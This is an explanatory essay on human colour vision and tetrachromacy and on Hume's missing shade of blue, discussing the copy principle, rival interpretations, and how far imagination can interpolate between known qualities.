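# Human tetrachromacy, Hume's missing shade of blue and imagining qualities never experienced

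## Colour dimensions, simple ideas and sensory imagining

A person can imagine the look of a lemon or the smell of coffee when neither is there. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that the mind draws nearly all such material from earlier experience, but he allowed one exception, a shade of blue that a person could imagine without ever having seen it. Colour science has since added a harder case. Most people have three types of light receptor for daylight vision, but some women have four, and a few of these women may see hues that nobody else can imagine. Both cases concern *qualities*, or what an experience is like for the person who has it, such as the look of a particular blue (philosophers also call this its phenomenal character). How far a person can imagine beyond the qualities they have experienced depends partly on how those qualities relate to one another,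 which is fairly well understood for colour, and partly on what counts as imagining one.

### Cones and metamers

The receptors for daylight vision are the *cones*. The three usual types are the S, M and L cones, most sensitive to short, middle and long wavelengths. A cone's response depends on how many photons it absorbs, and wavelength affects only the chance that a photon is absorbed. This principle, which vision scientists call univariance, means that no cone is a detector for a particular colour.

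Suppose a cone absorbs 10 in every 100 photons at one wavelength and 5 in every 100 at another. A thousand photons of the first light and two thousand of the second both produce 100 absorptions, so the cone responds identically. An eye with only this type of cone could never tell the two wavelengths apart, because a change of brightness could always make them match, and it would see only light and dark. Now suppose the eye has a second type of cone that absorbs 2 in every 100 photons at the first wavelength and 8 in every 100 at the second. The same two lights produce 20 and 160 absorptions in this cone. The ratio of the two cone types' absorptions differs between the wavelengths but does not change with brightness, so an eye that compares them can tell the lights apart.

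The general rule holds for any animal. In *Exploiting colour space geometry for visual stimulus design across animals*, the calculation of a receptor's catch multiplies the light's spectrum I by the receptor's sensitivity S at each wavelength λ and adds up the results:

qᵢ = ∫ Sᵢ(λ) I(λ) dλ

(The full version also has a term for the receptor's random activity in the dark.) An animal with n types of receptor gets n such numbers from each light, which fix a point in a space of n dimensions. Three types of cone give three dimensions. A person whose colour vision has three independent dimensions is a *trichromat*, and one with two, as in the common forms of colour blindness, is a *dichromat*.

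A spectrum can vary at every wavelength, but only three numbers describe the cones' response to it, so many different spectra must produce the same three numbers. Physically different lights that look the same to a given observer because they excite the cones in the same way are called *metamers*. *Sex and vision II* (Abramov, Gordon and colleagues, 2012) used the classic demonstration. One half of a small field showed a yellow-looking light with a dominant wavelength of 594 nanometres. The other half showed a mixture of a red-looking light at 668 nanometres and a green-looking light at 532 nanometres, and participants looked for the mixture that matched the yellow. Screens also rely on metamers. Their red, green and blue pixels excite the three types of cone in the same proportions as a lemon would, without reproducing the lemon's spectrum.

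The qualification "to a given observer" matters because someone whose L or M cones have a slightly different sensitivity will need a different mixture, and someone who could use a fourth type of cone might find that none of the available mixtures match.

### Opponent channels

The retina compares the responses of different cone types before it sends signals on. An *opponent channel* is a nerve signal that carries such a comparison, so that more of one colour means less of its opposite. One channel compares L with M, and another compares S with L and M together. A third signal adds the cone responses together and carries light and dark. *A generalized equation for the calculation of receptor noise limited colour distances* assumes, as models of animal vision commonly do, that N types of receptor feed N − 1 opponent mechanisms, leaving aside light and dark, which gives a trichromat two.

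The recoding makes sense because the sensitivities of the cones overlap, especially those of L and M, and their signals mostly rise and fall together. Belsten, Frady and Olshausen (2026), in *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes*, simulated cone responses to photographs of nature and computed the combinations that vary independently. These were the sum of all three cones, S against L and M, and L against M, nearly the same combinations that physiologists had found in the retina and in the relay between eye and cortex. The sum had more than ten times the variance of S against L and M, which in turn varied far more than L against M. Most of the variation across a natural scene is in brightness, and colour depends on small differences between cone signals.

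However, having a type of cone does not guarantee having the matching dimension of colour, because nerve fibres carry no label identifying the cones they connect to. Kotani and Ng (2025), in *A Computational Framework for Modeling Emergence of Color Vision in the Human Brain*, treat this as a central puzzle of colour vision, since the cortex must work out the right number of dimensions from the optic nerve's signals alone.

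### Colour space and the unique hues

Colour as we experience it also has three dimensions, hue, saturation and brightness, which are different from the responses of the three cones. Abramov and colleagues give the usual definitions. *Hue* is what people ordinarily mean by colour, such as red, yellow or green. *Saturation* is how deeply coloured the sensation is, so fire-engine red is highly saturated, pink is less so and white is not saturated at all. *Brightness* runs from black through grey to white, and for surfaces the proper term is *lightness*. The three dimensions can be pictured as a solid, with lightness running up the central axis, the hues arranged in a circle around it, and saturation increasing with distance from it.

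A *colour space* is an arrangement of colours in which distance represents how different they look. (The general term, for any sense, is *quality space*; musical tones have one too.) It is easily confused with the space of cone responses, which has a different shape. Hedjar, Toscani and Gegenfurtner (2025), in *Importance of hue*, point out that in spaces built on the cone-comparing channels, the smallest noticeable step in saturation is larger than the smallest noticeable step in hue, especially among the oranges, so equal distances in those spaces do not represent equal differences in appearance. Systems such as Munsell's instead aim to space colours by how different they look. When philosophers say that one blue lies between two others, they mean between them in appearance.

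Some hues also seem more basic than others. Orange looks like a yellowish red, but hardly anyone would call red a purplish orange. A hue that looks unmixed is called a *unique hue*, and for trichromats these are usually red, green, yellow and blue. The German physiologist Ewald Hering based his nineteenth-century theory of colour on these four, and noticed that no colour looks both red and green, or both yellow and blue. Describing the hues therefore takes four names, although three lights are enough to mix them. *Cone Photoreceptor Sensitivities and Unique Hue Chromatic Responses* traces the two classical theories of colour vision to this mismatch.

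Abramov and colleagues showed 105 people with normal colour vision half-second flashes of single wavelengths and asked them what percentage of the hue was red, yellow, green or blue. Nobody used red and green for the same flash, which is good evidence for the exclusive pairs. The experiment is weaker evidence that these four hues are the basic ones, since the participants had no other names to choose from, and Belsten and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people described colours using teal, lime, orange and purple. Bosten and Lawrence-Owen (2014) tested whether people pick out the unique hues more consistently than mixed ones, as they should if the unique hues are special. The participants did not, and a second sample of 58 people gave the same result.

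The four unique hues do not line up with the early opponent channels, although textbooks used to attribute red and green to the channel comparing L with M cones, and blue and yellow to the one comparing S cones with the other two. Apart from red, the unique hues tend to fall between the channels' axes, and red and green do not lie on a straight line through grey. Newall (2025), in *What is it like to be a tetrachromat?*, quotes the vision scientists John Mollon and Gabriele Jordan as saying that most colour scientists accept this. Researchers have since turned to the cortex, but so far they have not found dedicated red–green and blue–yellow cells there. Ambati, Narhi-Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the neural representations of color appearance*, scanned ten people while they rated how much redness, yellowness, greenness or blueness a coloured spiral contained. Colour-selective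 areas in and around hV4, a region of visual cortex, represented the hues by similarity whatever the task. Patterns resembling Hering's scheme appeared only in frontal and parietal regions, where they depended on which question the person was answering.

### Four hues from the statistics of nature

Belsten and colleagues look for the explanation in the natural environment. They collected 503 images from five data sets, excluding any that contained man-made objects because paints and dyes might carry human preferences into the data. They simulated the responses of S, M and L cones to more than 225 million pixels, then rescaled three independent combinations of these responses so that each varied equally. Most pixels were close to grey. Strongly coloured pixels were rare, but much more common than in a bell curve with the same spread, and they clustered in the red, yellow-green and blue directions.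 Some of these colours appear in only one pixel in 100,000 or one in a million, Olshausen remarks in *Here's Why Everything You See Is a Mix of Red, Yellow, Green, And Blue* (Nield, 2026), which is why smaller collections had missed the pattern.

The next step was to find an economical code for this distribution. Picture a colour as a point in the space and a small stock of arrows starting from grey. One describes the colour by stretching some of the arrows and laying them end to end until they reach the point; an arrow can shrink to nothing but cannot be reversed. For a colour x, arrows aᵢ and lengths sᵢ, the best description makes this quantity as small as possible:

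E = ½‖x − Σ sᵢaᵢ‖² + c Σ sᵢ,  with every sᵢ ≥ 0

The first term is the remaining error. The second is the total length of the path, weighted by a constant c, and it favours short descriptions that use few arrows. The method, known as *sparse coding*, also turns the arrows to minimise the average E over all the pixels. With five arrows, it produced red, yellow-green, blue, black and white. With six, it produced red, green, yellow, blue, black and white.

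The opposition between hues also emerged, although the formula doesn't require it. Red and green arrows partly cancel each other, so a path that uses both is longer than necessary, and the shortest description uses one or the other. In *Why Do Humans See Color in Four Hues?* (Optics & Photonics News, 2026), Olshausen compares this to a compass, since no one can go north and south at once. The researchers also tried two other sets of six arrows, one along the axes of the early opponent channels and one with teal, lime, orange and purple. Both left larger errors for paths of the same length. Rotating the best set of hues around the colour circle also gave worse results.

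This is the best account so far of why the unique hues are these four, but it explains less well why there are four. The researchers chose the number of arrows, and the data can be coded equally well with five, seven or eight (at seven, black splits into a brown and a dark bluish purple). They single out six because only six gives three exclusive pairs, but the exclusive pairs are part of what needed explaining. The model also treats pixels one at a time, with no shapes or edges, and the researchers left out one large collection of images whose statistics differed from the rest. The model has yet to be tested on human observers. If the account is right, the unique hues depend on the particular cones we have and the world we see with them, and different cones might have led to a different list. Belsten and colleagues propose rerunning the analysis with the receptors of other species.

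### Impressions, ideas and imagining

Hume knew none of this physiology and didn't need it to ask where the materials of thought come from. He opened *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) by dividing everything that comes before the mind into two kinds. *Impressions* are the forceful, lively perceptions people have when they see, feel pain or get angry. *Ideas* are the fainter ones they have when they remember, think or imagine. In the section *Division of the subject*, he describes an idea as the mind's copy of an impression, which remains after the impression has gone. Someone who sees a scarlet coat has an impression of scarlet, and when they picture the coat the next day, they have an idea of scarlet.

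Hume also divides impressions and ideas alike into simple and complex. *Complex* perceptions have parts that the mind can tell apart, as an apple has a colour, a taste and a smell. *Simple* ones have no such parts. Hume needs the distinction because people have ideas of things they have never met. His example in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748) is a virtuous horse. The mind gets the idea of virtue from its own feelings and the idea of a horse from seeing horses, then combines them. Under Hume's *copy principle*, only simple ideas have to come from experience, and every simple idea is copied from an earlier impression that resembles it.

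Hume counts each distinguishable shade as a simple idea, even if the shade is mixed in Hering's sense. Orange looks both reddish and yellowish, but one cannot separate the red in it from the yellow, as one can think of an apple's colour without its taste. Under the copy principle, then, having seen red and yellow is not by itself enough to give anyone an idea of orange.

Hume's ideas of colour are images, which is a narrower sense of "idea" than the current one. *Sensory imagining* is bringing a quality to mind as if perceiving it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers sometimes separate imagining from supposing and conceiving because only imagining needs a quasi-sensory representation of its object. Stein (2024) calls the distinction between sensory and propositional imagination (imagining *that* something is so) a basic one. Someone can suppose that the car outside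 is dark green, and work out that it will be hard to see at night, without picturing green. Similarly, a description such as "the blue halfway between these two, and a little lighter" may pick out exactly one colour, and a listener can understand it and use it to order paint but still fail to picture the shade. A person who tries to imagine that blue may also picture a neighbouring shade instead.

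### Four steps beyond experience

We can use a colour space to describe how far an unfamiliar colour lies from familiar ones. There are four cases, ordered roughly by this distance.

1. *A missing point between known colours.* Someone has seen every blue but one, and the missing blue has a slightly lighter neighbour and a slightly darker one. Working out a quality that lies between known ones is *interpolation*.

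2. *A point past the edge.* Someone knows a run of ever more saturated blue-greens and tries for one beyond the last. This is *extrapolation*. The colour called olo is a real instance: researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, produced it by aiming laser light at individual cones, and according to PsyPost's *Scientists create a new color never before seen by human eyes* the people who saw it found a deep blue-green that no natural or artificial light could match.

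3. *A combination that never occurs.* Reddish green is the standard example. Everyone with normal colour vision knows both ingredients, but a colour space that puts red and green at opposite ends of an axis has no place for a colour with some of each.

4. *A new dimension.* Here the colour differs from all the familiar ones in a direction that the space lacks. Newall's comparison is with red and green themselves, which to a trichromat seem to be laid over the blues and yellows of the spectrum and turn them into purples and oranges. A *new hue*, one that is neither a familiar unique hue nor a mixture or shade of them, would be laid over red, green, yellow and blue in the same way.

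## Hume's missing shade of blue

Hume thought that a person could imagine a missing shade between colours they already knew. He raised this case as an objection to his own copy principle, which he had stated a few paragraphs earlier, because the person would have a simple idea that copied no earlier impression.

### The argument for the copy principle

In *Of the Origin of our Ideas*, the opening section of the *Treatise*, Hume begins by claiming that every simple idea has a simple impression that resembles it exactly except in force and liveliness, and that every simple impression has such an idea. The red that people picture in the dark, he says, differs only in degree from the red they see in sunshine. Since he cannot go through every simple idea, he challenges anyone who doubts the claim to produce a simple idea without a matching impression, or a simple impression without a matching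 idea, and he is certain that nobody can.

Hume then argues that the impressions cause the ideas. He reasons that the two are paired too regularly for it to be an accident, so one must depend on the other, and the impressions come first. To give a child the idea of orange, an adult shows the child something orange, and nobody would try to make the child see orange by getting them to think of it first. Hume also says that people born blind or deaf lack the corresponding ideas as well as the impressions, and that even someone with a working sense of taste can't form a proper idea of the taste of pineapple without having eaten it. In the *Enquiry* he adds that complex ideas, when he takes them apart, always turn out to consist of copies of impressions. He includes the idea of God, which he says people form by taking the goodness and wisdom they find in their own minds and increasing them without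 limit.

The third part of Hume's formula is that simple ideas "exactly represent" their impressions. Cottrell points out in *Unperceived Existence and Hume's Theory of Ideas* that Hume argues only for the other two parts, resemblance and causation. Either Hume left representation out of the principle itself, or he assumed that copying something is enough to represent it.

Hume uses the principle to test whether words have meaning. If he suspects that a philosopher's term has none, he asks "from what impression is that supposed idea derived?", and if he finds no such impression, his suspicion grows. He applies this test early on to *substance*, the thing that supposedly underlies an object's qualities. If the eyes supplied this idea it would be a colour, if the ears did it would be a sound, and nobody thinks that substance is either. Inner impressions are passions and emotions, and none of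 these represents a substance. Hume concludes that people have no idea of substance beyond a collection of qualities. The idea of gold, for example, is of something yellow, heavy and malleable that melts, and when people discover that gold dissolves in aqua regia, they add that quality to the collection.

Hume similarly traces the necessary connection between cause and effect to a feeling of expectation in the observer. According to Narita (2015), he also applies the copy principle to space and time, and even to vice and virtue. If a simple idea can arise without a corresponding impression, failing to find the impression no longer shows that a word is meaningless.

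### The missing shade

Hume imagines a man who has been able to see for thirty years and knows colours of all kinds except one shade of blue, which he has never seen. Someone shows him all the other shades of blue, in order from the deepest to the lightest. Hume thinks it is obvious that the man will "perceive a blank" where the shade is missing, because the two shades beside the gap differ more than any other adjacent pair. Hume then asks whether the man could form the idea of the missing shade from his own imagination.

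Hume believes few people would deny that someone could imagine the missing shade without ever having seen it. He concludes that simple ideas do not always come from matching impressions, but adds that the case is "so particular and singular" that it is scarcely worth noticing and gives no reason to change the general maxim. Nine years after the *Treatise*, he printed the same passage almost word for word in the *Enquiry*. *Hume's Missing Shade of Blue, Interpreted as Involving Habitual Spectra* (Johnson 1984) reports Bernard Rollin's remark that Hume was revising the material anyway and could easily have dropped the case if it had embarrassed him.

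Before the thought experiment, Hume argues that each shade has its own idea. If neighbouring shades always shared an idea, the first shade in the row would share its idea with the second, the second with the third, and so on, until the deepest blue and the palest had the same idea, which is absurd. This answers a critic who might say that the man already had the idea of the missing blue because it is the same as the idea of the blue next to it.

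It follows only that at least one pair of neighbours must differ, but Hume needs every pair to differ. He could add that no place in the row is special, so that a difference anywhere means a difference everywhere, but he doesn't. The argument also depends on taking "the same" to mean strictly identical, because the two ends of a row can look different even when every pair of neighbours looks the same. If someone can just tell apart two blues that differ by 1 unit of lightness, a blue at 40 looks the same to them as one at 40.6, and 40.6 looks the same as 41.2, but 40 and 41.2 look different. *Critique of first argument against the thesis* makes the related objection that a person who can tell red from green needn't be able to tell every shade from every other, and so may not have a separate idea for each.

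Still, if Hume is right that the missing blue needs an idea of its own, the case contradicts the claim that every simple idea has its own earlier impression. It doesn't contradict the weaker claim that people need *some* impressions before they can have simple ideas, since the man gets his new blue from other blues, and a man who had been blind for those thirty years would have no blues to get it from. *Critique of first argument against the thesis* even counts the case as support for Hume, because the new idea plainly derives from impressions, though of different shades.

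That is true of derivation in a loose sense, but Hume's claim was about copying, which requires an impression that both causes the idea and exactly resembles it. The impressions of the neighbouring blues cause the new idea but don't exactly resemble it, and the impression that would never occurred. Representation is also a problem because, on Cottrell's account, Hume seems to hold that an idea represents a particular quality by being a copy of an impression of that quality. An idea of blue that wasn't copied from an impression would then fail to represent the missing shade, however well it matched it. Hume never explains what else could make it an idea *of* that shade.

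### Whether Hume can keep the principle

Hume's readers have struggled to understand why he challenges anyone to produce a counterexample, produces one himself and calmly carries on. Johnson objects that a single exception refutes a universal rule as well as a thousand would. He adds that this exception is not isolated, because all simple ideas fall into series of resembling instances, and any instance could be the missing one. Hume surely knew that the problem extends beyond one shade, since he writes "one particular shade of blue, for instance" and mentions sounds in the same paragraph. When he calls the case singular, he must mean the kind of case, and the question is what makes that kind so rare or so harmless.

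Hume may never have meant the missing shade as a real exception. Nelson (1989), in *Hume's Missing Shade of Blue Re-viewed*, thinks it incredible that a philosopher of Hume's ability would contradict himself so openly twice, nine years apart. He explains the passage by Hume's view that we can always conceive of an exception to a truth about the world, but not to a truth by definition, such as that bachelors are unmarried. On this reading, Hume used the missing shade as a conceivable exception to show that the copy principle is a discovery about human beings and not a disguised definition. Conceiving of the exception doesn't make the principle false, just as picturing a struck billiard ball rising straight into the air doesn't make billiard balls behave that way.

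This fits Hume's cautious opening, that such an idea is "not absolutely impossible", but little else in the passage. He asks what a person could do and expects his readers to agree that they could do it. A page later he says that the "exceptions are very rare", implying that some exist. He also says that the case "may serve as a proof". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume*, a proof in the *Treatise* is reasoning from experience whose conclusion is free from doubt, though he may be using the word loosely here. If he needed only a conceivable exception, he could have said that human minds might have worked differently, without describing a person with thirty years of sight and a row of blues.

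Nelson also discusses a 1978 proposal by R. Cummins that having an idea of a shade means being able to recognise it. A man who knows the rest of the row could very likely recognise the missing blue when shown it, so he would already have the idea and the case would not be odd. Nelson objects that Hume calls the case "contradictory", and on this reading there is no contradiction to explain. A simpler objection is that the man might recognise the shade by seeing that it fits between its neighbours, without having pictured it beforehand. Hume's ideas are images, so being able to recognise the shade is not enough for having an idea of it in his sense.

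Others give up the claim that a shade of blue is a simple idea. John Locke, the English philosopher whose theory of ideas Hume was reworking, had treated shades as "simple modes" of blue, or particular ways in which the one idea of blue can occur. If Hume had agreed, the man would need only a new mode of an idea he already had, not a new simple idea. But Hume uses the row of shades to argue against this view. *Critique of first argument against the thesis* still recommends dropping the simplicity of colour ideas, because people probably put together even the idea of red from many reds. That may be good advice, but following it means giving up part of Hume's theory to keep the rest.

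A subtler version keeps shades simple and relies on resemblance. In a note he added to the *Treatise*, Hume says that simple ideas can resemble one another without sharing a part. Blue is more like green than like scarlet, though none of the three has components. He uses this to explain *distinctions of reason*, which the mind can draw without being able to separate the things distinguished. Someone who sees a globe of white marble cannot separate its colour from its shape. But after seeing a globe of black marble and a cube of white marble, they notice that the white globe resembles the black one in one way and the cube in another, and they learn to attend to the shape or the colour by keeping one of these resemblances in mind.

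This account explains how the man can put the blues in order. Every shade on the table resembles the others in being blue, and resembles some more than others in depth. He can therefore find the blank by comparing these resemblances, even though a shade's blueness and depth are not separable parts of it. But the account doesn't explain how he forms an image of the missing shade. In the marble case, the observer has seen all the objects and only needs to compare them, whereas the man has never seen the missing blue. Hume does not return to the missing shade in the *Treatise* after setting out distinctions of reason, so we can't tell whether he thought they helped.

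Hume assumes that people can pick out a simple idea just by looking inward. He tells doubters to satisfy themselves by running over as many simple ideas as they please, and gives the idea of red as his example. Someone who offers a shade of blue as a counterexample makes the same assumption. One could object to it by treating simple ideas as theoretical posits, which Hume infers to explain thinking, as a chemist might infer an element before isolating it, but the objection would apply to Hume as well.

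### Habit and Newton's colours

Johnson's own interpretation gives weight to the man's thirty years of seeing colours. He suggests that Hume modelled colour on causation, where a long run of similar experiences builds a habit of expectation. Similarly, long experience with colours might build a *habitual spectrum*, an ordered set of expectations about how colours follow one another. A small child in a paint shop would see each colour as unrelated to the rest, whereas the man would have the habits he needs to imagine the missing shade. The exception would then be rare because it needs special preparation.

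Johnson offers this as the most likely explanation of Hume's confidence, but argues that it is wrong. If it were right, children would be unable to imagine a shade they had not seen, and he knows of no evidence that they are. People with different experiences of colour would also build different spectra, yet Navaho speakers, who use one word for blue and green, distinguish and order colour samples much as English speakers do. Finally, people would be surer that red excludes blue than that sepia excludes puce, because they have seen the first pair more often, but everyone is certain of both.

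The objections are weaker than Johnson thinks. He has no evidence about children's imagination either way. The cross-cultural research tested people on colours in front of them, so it provides little evidence about colours they had never seen, and being certain that two colours exclude each other isn't the same as picturing either. The best evidence against the interpretation, at least as an account of Hume, is the added note on resemblance, which Johnson cites. If blue is more like green than like scarlet, and this belongs to the ideas themselves, then the order of the colours does not come from habit. Johnson concludes that colours stand in their relations essentially, so that a person acquires a whole set of colour ideas or none. That seems right about the places of colours, since one could hardly understand where a blue belongs without some grasp of its neighbours, but it doesn't follow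 that someone who knows a colour's place can imagine how it looks.

Eric Schliesser argued in 2004 that the passage shows Hume's ignorance of optics. Isaac Newton had split sunlight with prisms and described an "indefinite" variety of gradations between the main colours. On Schliesser's reading, neighbouring lights in this series look exactly alike, so a colour can change into a very different one by steps too small to see, which Hume called absurd.

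*Hume's Colors and Newton's Colored Lights* answers that Schliesser has confused two uses of the word "colour". For Hume, colours are impressions, and he deliberately leaves their physical causes to anatomists and natural philosophers. Lights that differ physically but look the same give a single impression and therefore a single idea. Newton reported as many degrees of colour as there were sorts of rays, and did not say that neighbouring rays look alike.

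The reply succeeds against the charge of ignorance, which the text doesn't support anyway. It doesn't rescue the argument about the row of shades, because small differences also cause a problem within experience, whatever Newton thought. If two impressions are the same whenever they look the same, then the blue at 40 is the same as the blue at 40.6, and the blue at 40.6 is the same as the blue at 41.2, yet the blue at 40 differs from the blue at 41.2.

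Schliesser has a better point about method. As Schliesser applies it, one of Newton's rules of reasoning would have required Hume to investigate even a minor exception, because the exception might lead to a better rule. *Hume's Colors and Newton's Colored Lights* largely concedes this.

The better rule would limit the exception to cases like the missing shade, which has known and very similar neighbours in a series that the man already understands. With that condition added, Hume can admit a counterexample to his principle and still use most of his test. Johnson thinks that the test becomes pointless once people can reach ideas by way of a series. But a defender of substance would have to name such a series, and no series of qualities places substance between, say, yellow and heaviness. In the *Enquiry*, Hume claims only that a missing impression should "confirm our suspicion", and a rule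 with known exceptions can do that. He was wrong to say that the principle holds without exception. He was probably right that this exception did not help his opponents, but he still needed to find out how far it extended.

### From 40 and 50 to 45

Suppose that the blues on the table have the same hue and saturation and differ only in lightness, measured on a scale whose equal steps look equal. They stand at 30, 35, 40, 50 and 55. The other steps are all 5, but between 40 and 50 the step is 10. Interpolation gives the missing value:

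(40 + 50) / 2 = 45

Johnson describes a slightly different procedure, which several defenders of Hume have proposed. The man notices the usual difference in lightness between neighbouring blues, then imagines adding it to the darker shade beside the gap or subtracting it from the lighter one. If those two shades have lightness 40 and 50 and the usual difference is 5, both methods give 45.

Following the pattern of steps and taking the midpoint between neighbours can give different answers if the steps are uneven. For example, in a series of blues with lightness 30, 33, 37, 48 and 55, a person who sees that the steps grow by 1 each time (3, 4, 5, 6, 7) will put the missing shade at 42, while the midpoint between 37 and 48 is 42.5. The difference is tiny, but it shows that there is a choice of rule even in this simple case. If the neighbours also differ in saturation, the midpoint calculation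 applies to each dimension separately. The midpoint between a blue of lightness 40 and saturation 60 and a blue of lightness 50 and saturation 50 has lightness 45 and saturation 55.

Hume does not distinguish between three things the man might do: notice the gap, specify what would fill it, or imagine the shade.

A person can notice the gap by comparing the differences between neighbouring shades, 10 against 5, without having any idea of the missing blue. Noticing it may also be harder than Hume supposed. *Critique of first argument against the thesis* describes a large paint-shop chart with one swatch cut out and the edges joined, and doubts that a customer would see the join without help. If people can barely tell neighbouring shades apart, one doubled step will be easy to miss. If shades form a true continuum, removing one leaves no visible gap, because there are others as close as you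 like on either side. Hume's blank therefore requires either a finite row of shades or the removal of a whole stretch of the continuum. *Hume's Colors and Newton's Colored Lights* takes him to have meant a finite row, in keeping with his view that space is not infinitely divisible.

Specifying the missing shade goes further, since the man describes it by its place between its neighbours, but he can do this without picturing it. *Argument against the Thesis* calls him Blake and the shade blue-227. Blake could ask a shop assistant for paint darker than blue-226 and lighter than blue-228, and have the assistant adjust the mixture until it was right. But by the time he saw that the paint was correct, he would also have an impression of the shade, and until then he may have had nothing in mind except the instructions.

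Philosophers of the period knew the distinction from geometry. René Descartes observed that people can understand the difference between a figure with a thousand sides and one with ten thousand, although their blurred mental images of the two look the same. He took this as evidence of a power of pure intellect, which Hume rejects. Yet Hume makes a similar remark about large numbers. He says that people who speak of a thousand have no adequate idea of it, only the power to produce one through the decimal system, and that this doesn't harm their reasoning. A man who can specify shade 45 and order the paint might be in the same position.

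To imagine the shade, he must bring shade 45 to mind as if seeing it. This isn't obviously among the powers Hume lists, which are compounding, transposing, augmenting and diminishing what experience provides. Compounding the ideas of 40 and 50 gives two blues side by side. Augmenting and diminishing look more promising, since one could start from 40 and increase the lightness. Or, as *Critique of first argument against the thesis* suggests, Hume might count a lighter blue as a diminished version of a darker one, though he lists no power to find a quality between two others, such as a blue-green between blue and green.

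According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, augmenting an idea means repeating one of its parts and adding the repetition back, which could turn the idea of a hill into the idea of a mountain. A simple idea has no parts to repeat or remove. Hume's note on resemblance adds to the difficulty, because he says there that the degree of a quality is not distinct from the quality, so each degree of lightness would need a new simple idea.

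The same difficulty affects Hume's account of the idea of God. If people can increase goodness beyond every degree they have met, they can produce new degrees of a simple quality, and the missing shade is neither an exception nor unusual. If they can't, he can't explain either the idea of God or the missing blue. He would have done better to accept interpolation as another power of the mind and ask what its limits are.

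### Removing more shades

One way to look for the limits is to remove more shades from the row. The man started with blues at 30, 35, 40, 50 and 55. If he has never seen 40 either, the gap runs from 35 to 50 and has room for two shades, at 40 and 45. If 35 and 50 are also removed, he has only 30 and 55, and he cannot notice a gap because he has never seen an ordinary step to compare it with. He can still specify as many shades as he likes between the two, but whether he can picture them is much less clear than it was for 45.

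Hume gives no reason why the man should stop after one success. If his idea of shade 45 is as good as a copy of an impression, he can use it to find the shade between 40 and 45, and so on. Starting from two known shades, n rounds of halving every gap produce 2ⁿ − 1 new ones, so five rounds would give him 31 new ideas from 2 impressions. Most of his simple ideas of blue would then have no impressions of their own. Such exceptions are very rare in ordinary life because people who have had their sight for thirty years have seen nearly every shade, but this doesn't limit the power to form new ideas.

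In practice, the imprecision of the man's imagination must limit the process. Suppose that each shade he imagines misses its target by about 1 unit. This hardly matters when he imagines a shade midway between 40 and 50. After three rounds of halving, however, neighbouring shades are only 1.25 apart, and a shade meant to fall midway between two of them, 0.625 from each, may land beyond either one. He might go on imagining shades, but he could no longer rely on their being the ones he meant.

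Very large gaps raise a different problem. The argument doesn't depend on the missing colour being blue, so we can suppose instead that a child has never seen any colour between red and yellow. That gap includes orange, Hume's own example of an idea that a child gets from seeing the colour. If people could interpolate across any distance, the child would need only red and yellow to form the idea of orange. Hume evidently thinks that the child needs more. The ability to interpolate must therefore fail somewhere between a single shade of blue and the whole range of oranges, and Hume doesn't say where or why.

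The ability to fill the gap probably doesn't fail at an exact number of missing shades. As the gap widens, the neighbouring shades resemble the missing colour less and are less useful for imagining it. It also becomes less clear how to find the midpoint. Yellow and blue lie roughly opposite each other on the circle of hues, so halfway between them in the colour solid is a near-grey, but somebody who thinks of mixing paints will expect green. Plausibly, people fill small gaps well, if they fill them at all, and larger ones progressively worse. The missing shade supports no stronger conclusion than this. Johnson suggests that a person might also extend a series to imagine sounds too high for any human to hear, or colours that only bees can see. But a quality beyond the end of a series has a neighbour on only one side, and the *Enquiry* denies that people can imagine the qualities of a sense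 they lack entirely, since it says that other creatures may have senses of which people can form no conception.

### Tones and tastes

Tones suit Hume's case well because they lie along a line. Equal steps in pitch are equal ratios of frequency, so the note halfway between an A at 440 hertz and a B at 494 hertz has a frequency of √(440 × 494), or about 466 hertz. A singer who had never heard that note, but knew the ones around it, could probably imagine sliding up from the A and stopping halfway. At least, nothing about hearing makes this less likely than imagining the missing shade of blue.

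When Johnson is sight-reading on the trombone and reaches a large, unfamiliar interval, he sometimes can't hear the next note in his head. He puts the slide in the right position, sets his lips, and is surprised when the correct note comes out. Only afterwards can he imagine it in the melody. He mentions this as a case where the instrument supplies the sound and the mind doesn't have to, but it is also a reason for caution, because it shows that someone can specify a quality without being able to imagine it. Johnson knows from the printed note exactly which pitch to play, and he has surely heard that pitch before, but he still can't imagine it as the next note.

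Tastes are harder than colours to arrange in a series, though it can be done with sugar solutions of increasing strength. If one solution were left out, its sweetness should be about as easy or difficult to imagine as the missing blue. Pineapple doesn't belong to any series that people know in advance. Its taste might be complex, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests an apple's might be, with a sweet part and a tart part. A person who had tasted all the parts separately should then be able to combine them, and Hume would be wrong about pineapple. If the taste is simple, the person needs to know similar tastes and have a sense of where pineapple lies among them, and most people who have never eaten it have neither. Hume can therefore hold that nobody can imagine the taste of pineapple without having eaten it, and that somebody can imagine the missing blue, provided the difference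 is how much the person knows of the surrounding qualities, but that distinction isn't part of his official principle.

### Testing the case

Everything so far rests on Hume's expectation that readers will agree with him. Their agreement is poor evidence, because they have all seen the missing shade or one they couldn't tell apart from it. Nelson says there is no shade of blue he could be sure he had never seen. The only suitable subject he can think of is someone born blind who has just gained sight, but that person would not understand the experimenter's request.

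Neither Johnson nor Nelson reports a direct test of Hume's case or any measurement of how precisely people imagine colours. In the closest experiment Johnson describes, people imagined gratings of black and white stripes receding into the distance and judged how far away the gratings were when the stripes blurred into grey. Imagined vertical stripes stayed distinct at greater distances than slanted ones. A separate group who looked at real gratings showed the same difference, which none of the people imagining them had known about.

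Psychologists disagreed about why. Some proposed that imagining and perceiving share an inborn medium, which limits both in the same ways. Others proposed that people have picked up tacit knowledge of how stripes look and reason from it without noticing. A shared medium might be able to produce the missing blue by taking on a state between two familiar ones. If imagery depends on tacit knowledge, a person could imagine the missing blue only to the extent that they knew from other blues how it should look. The experiment can't show whether anyone imagines an unseen shade, since all the participants had seen stripes.

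A proper test would have to get round Nelson's difficulty about past experience, and an artificial sound would suit this better than blue. An experimenter could synthesise a series of timbres that nobody has ever heard, each slightly different from the last, and teach people all but one. Picking the missing sound out of a set wouldn't be enough, because listeners could choose whichever one seemed to fit between its neighbours, as Blake does with his paint. The experimenter would need to ask them to imagine the sound first, then play single sounds near it and ask whether each was brighter or duller than the imagined one. Judgements about as precise as those for learned timbres would be evidence of imagining, though listeners might still be comparing each sound with remembered neighbours. If the judgements clustered around a neighbouring timbre, the listeners would have been imagining a familiar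 sound and taking it for a new one.

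## Colours that ordinary light does not produce

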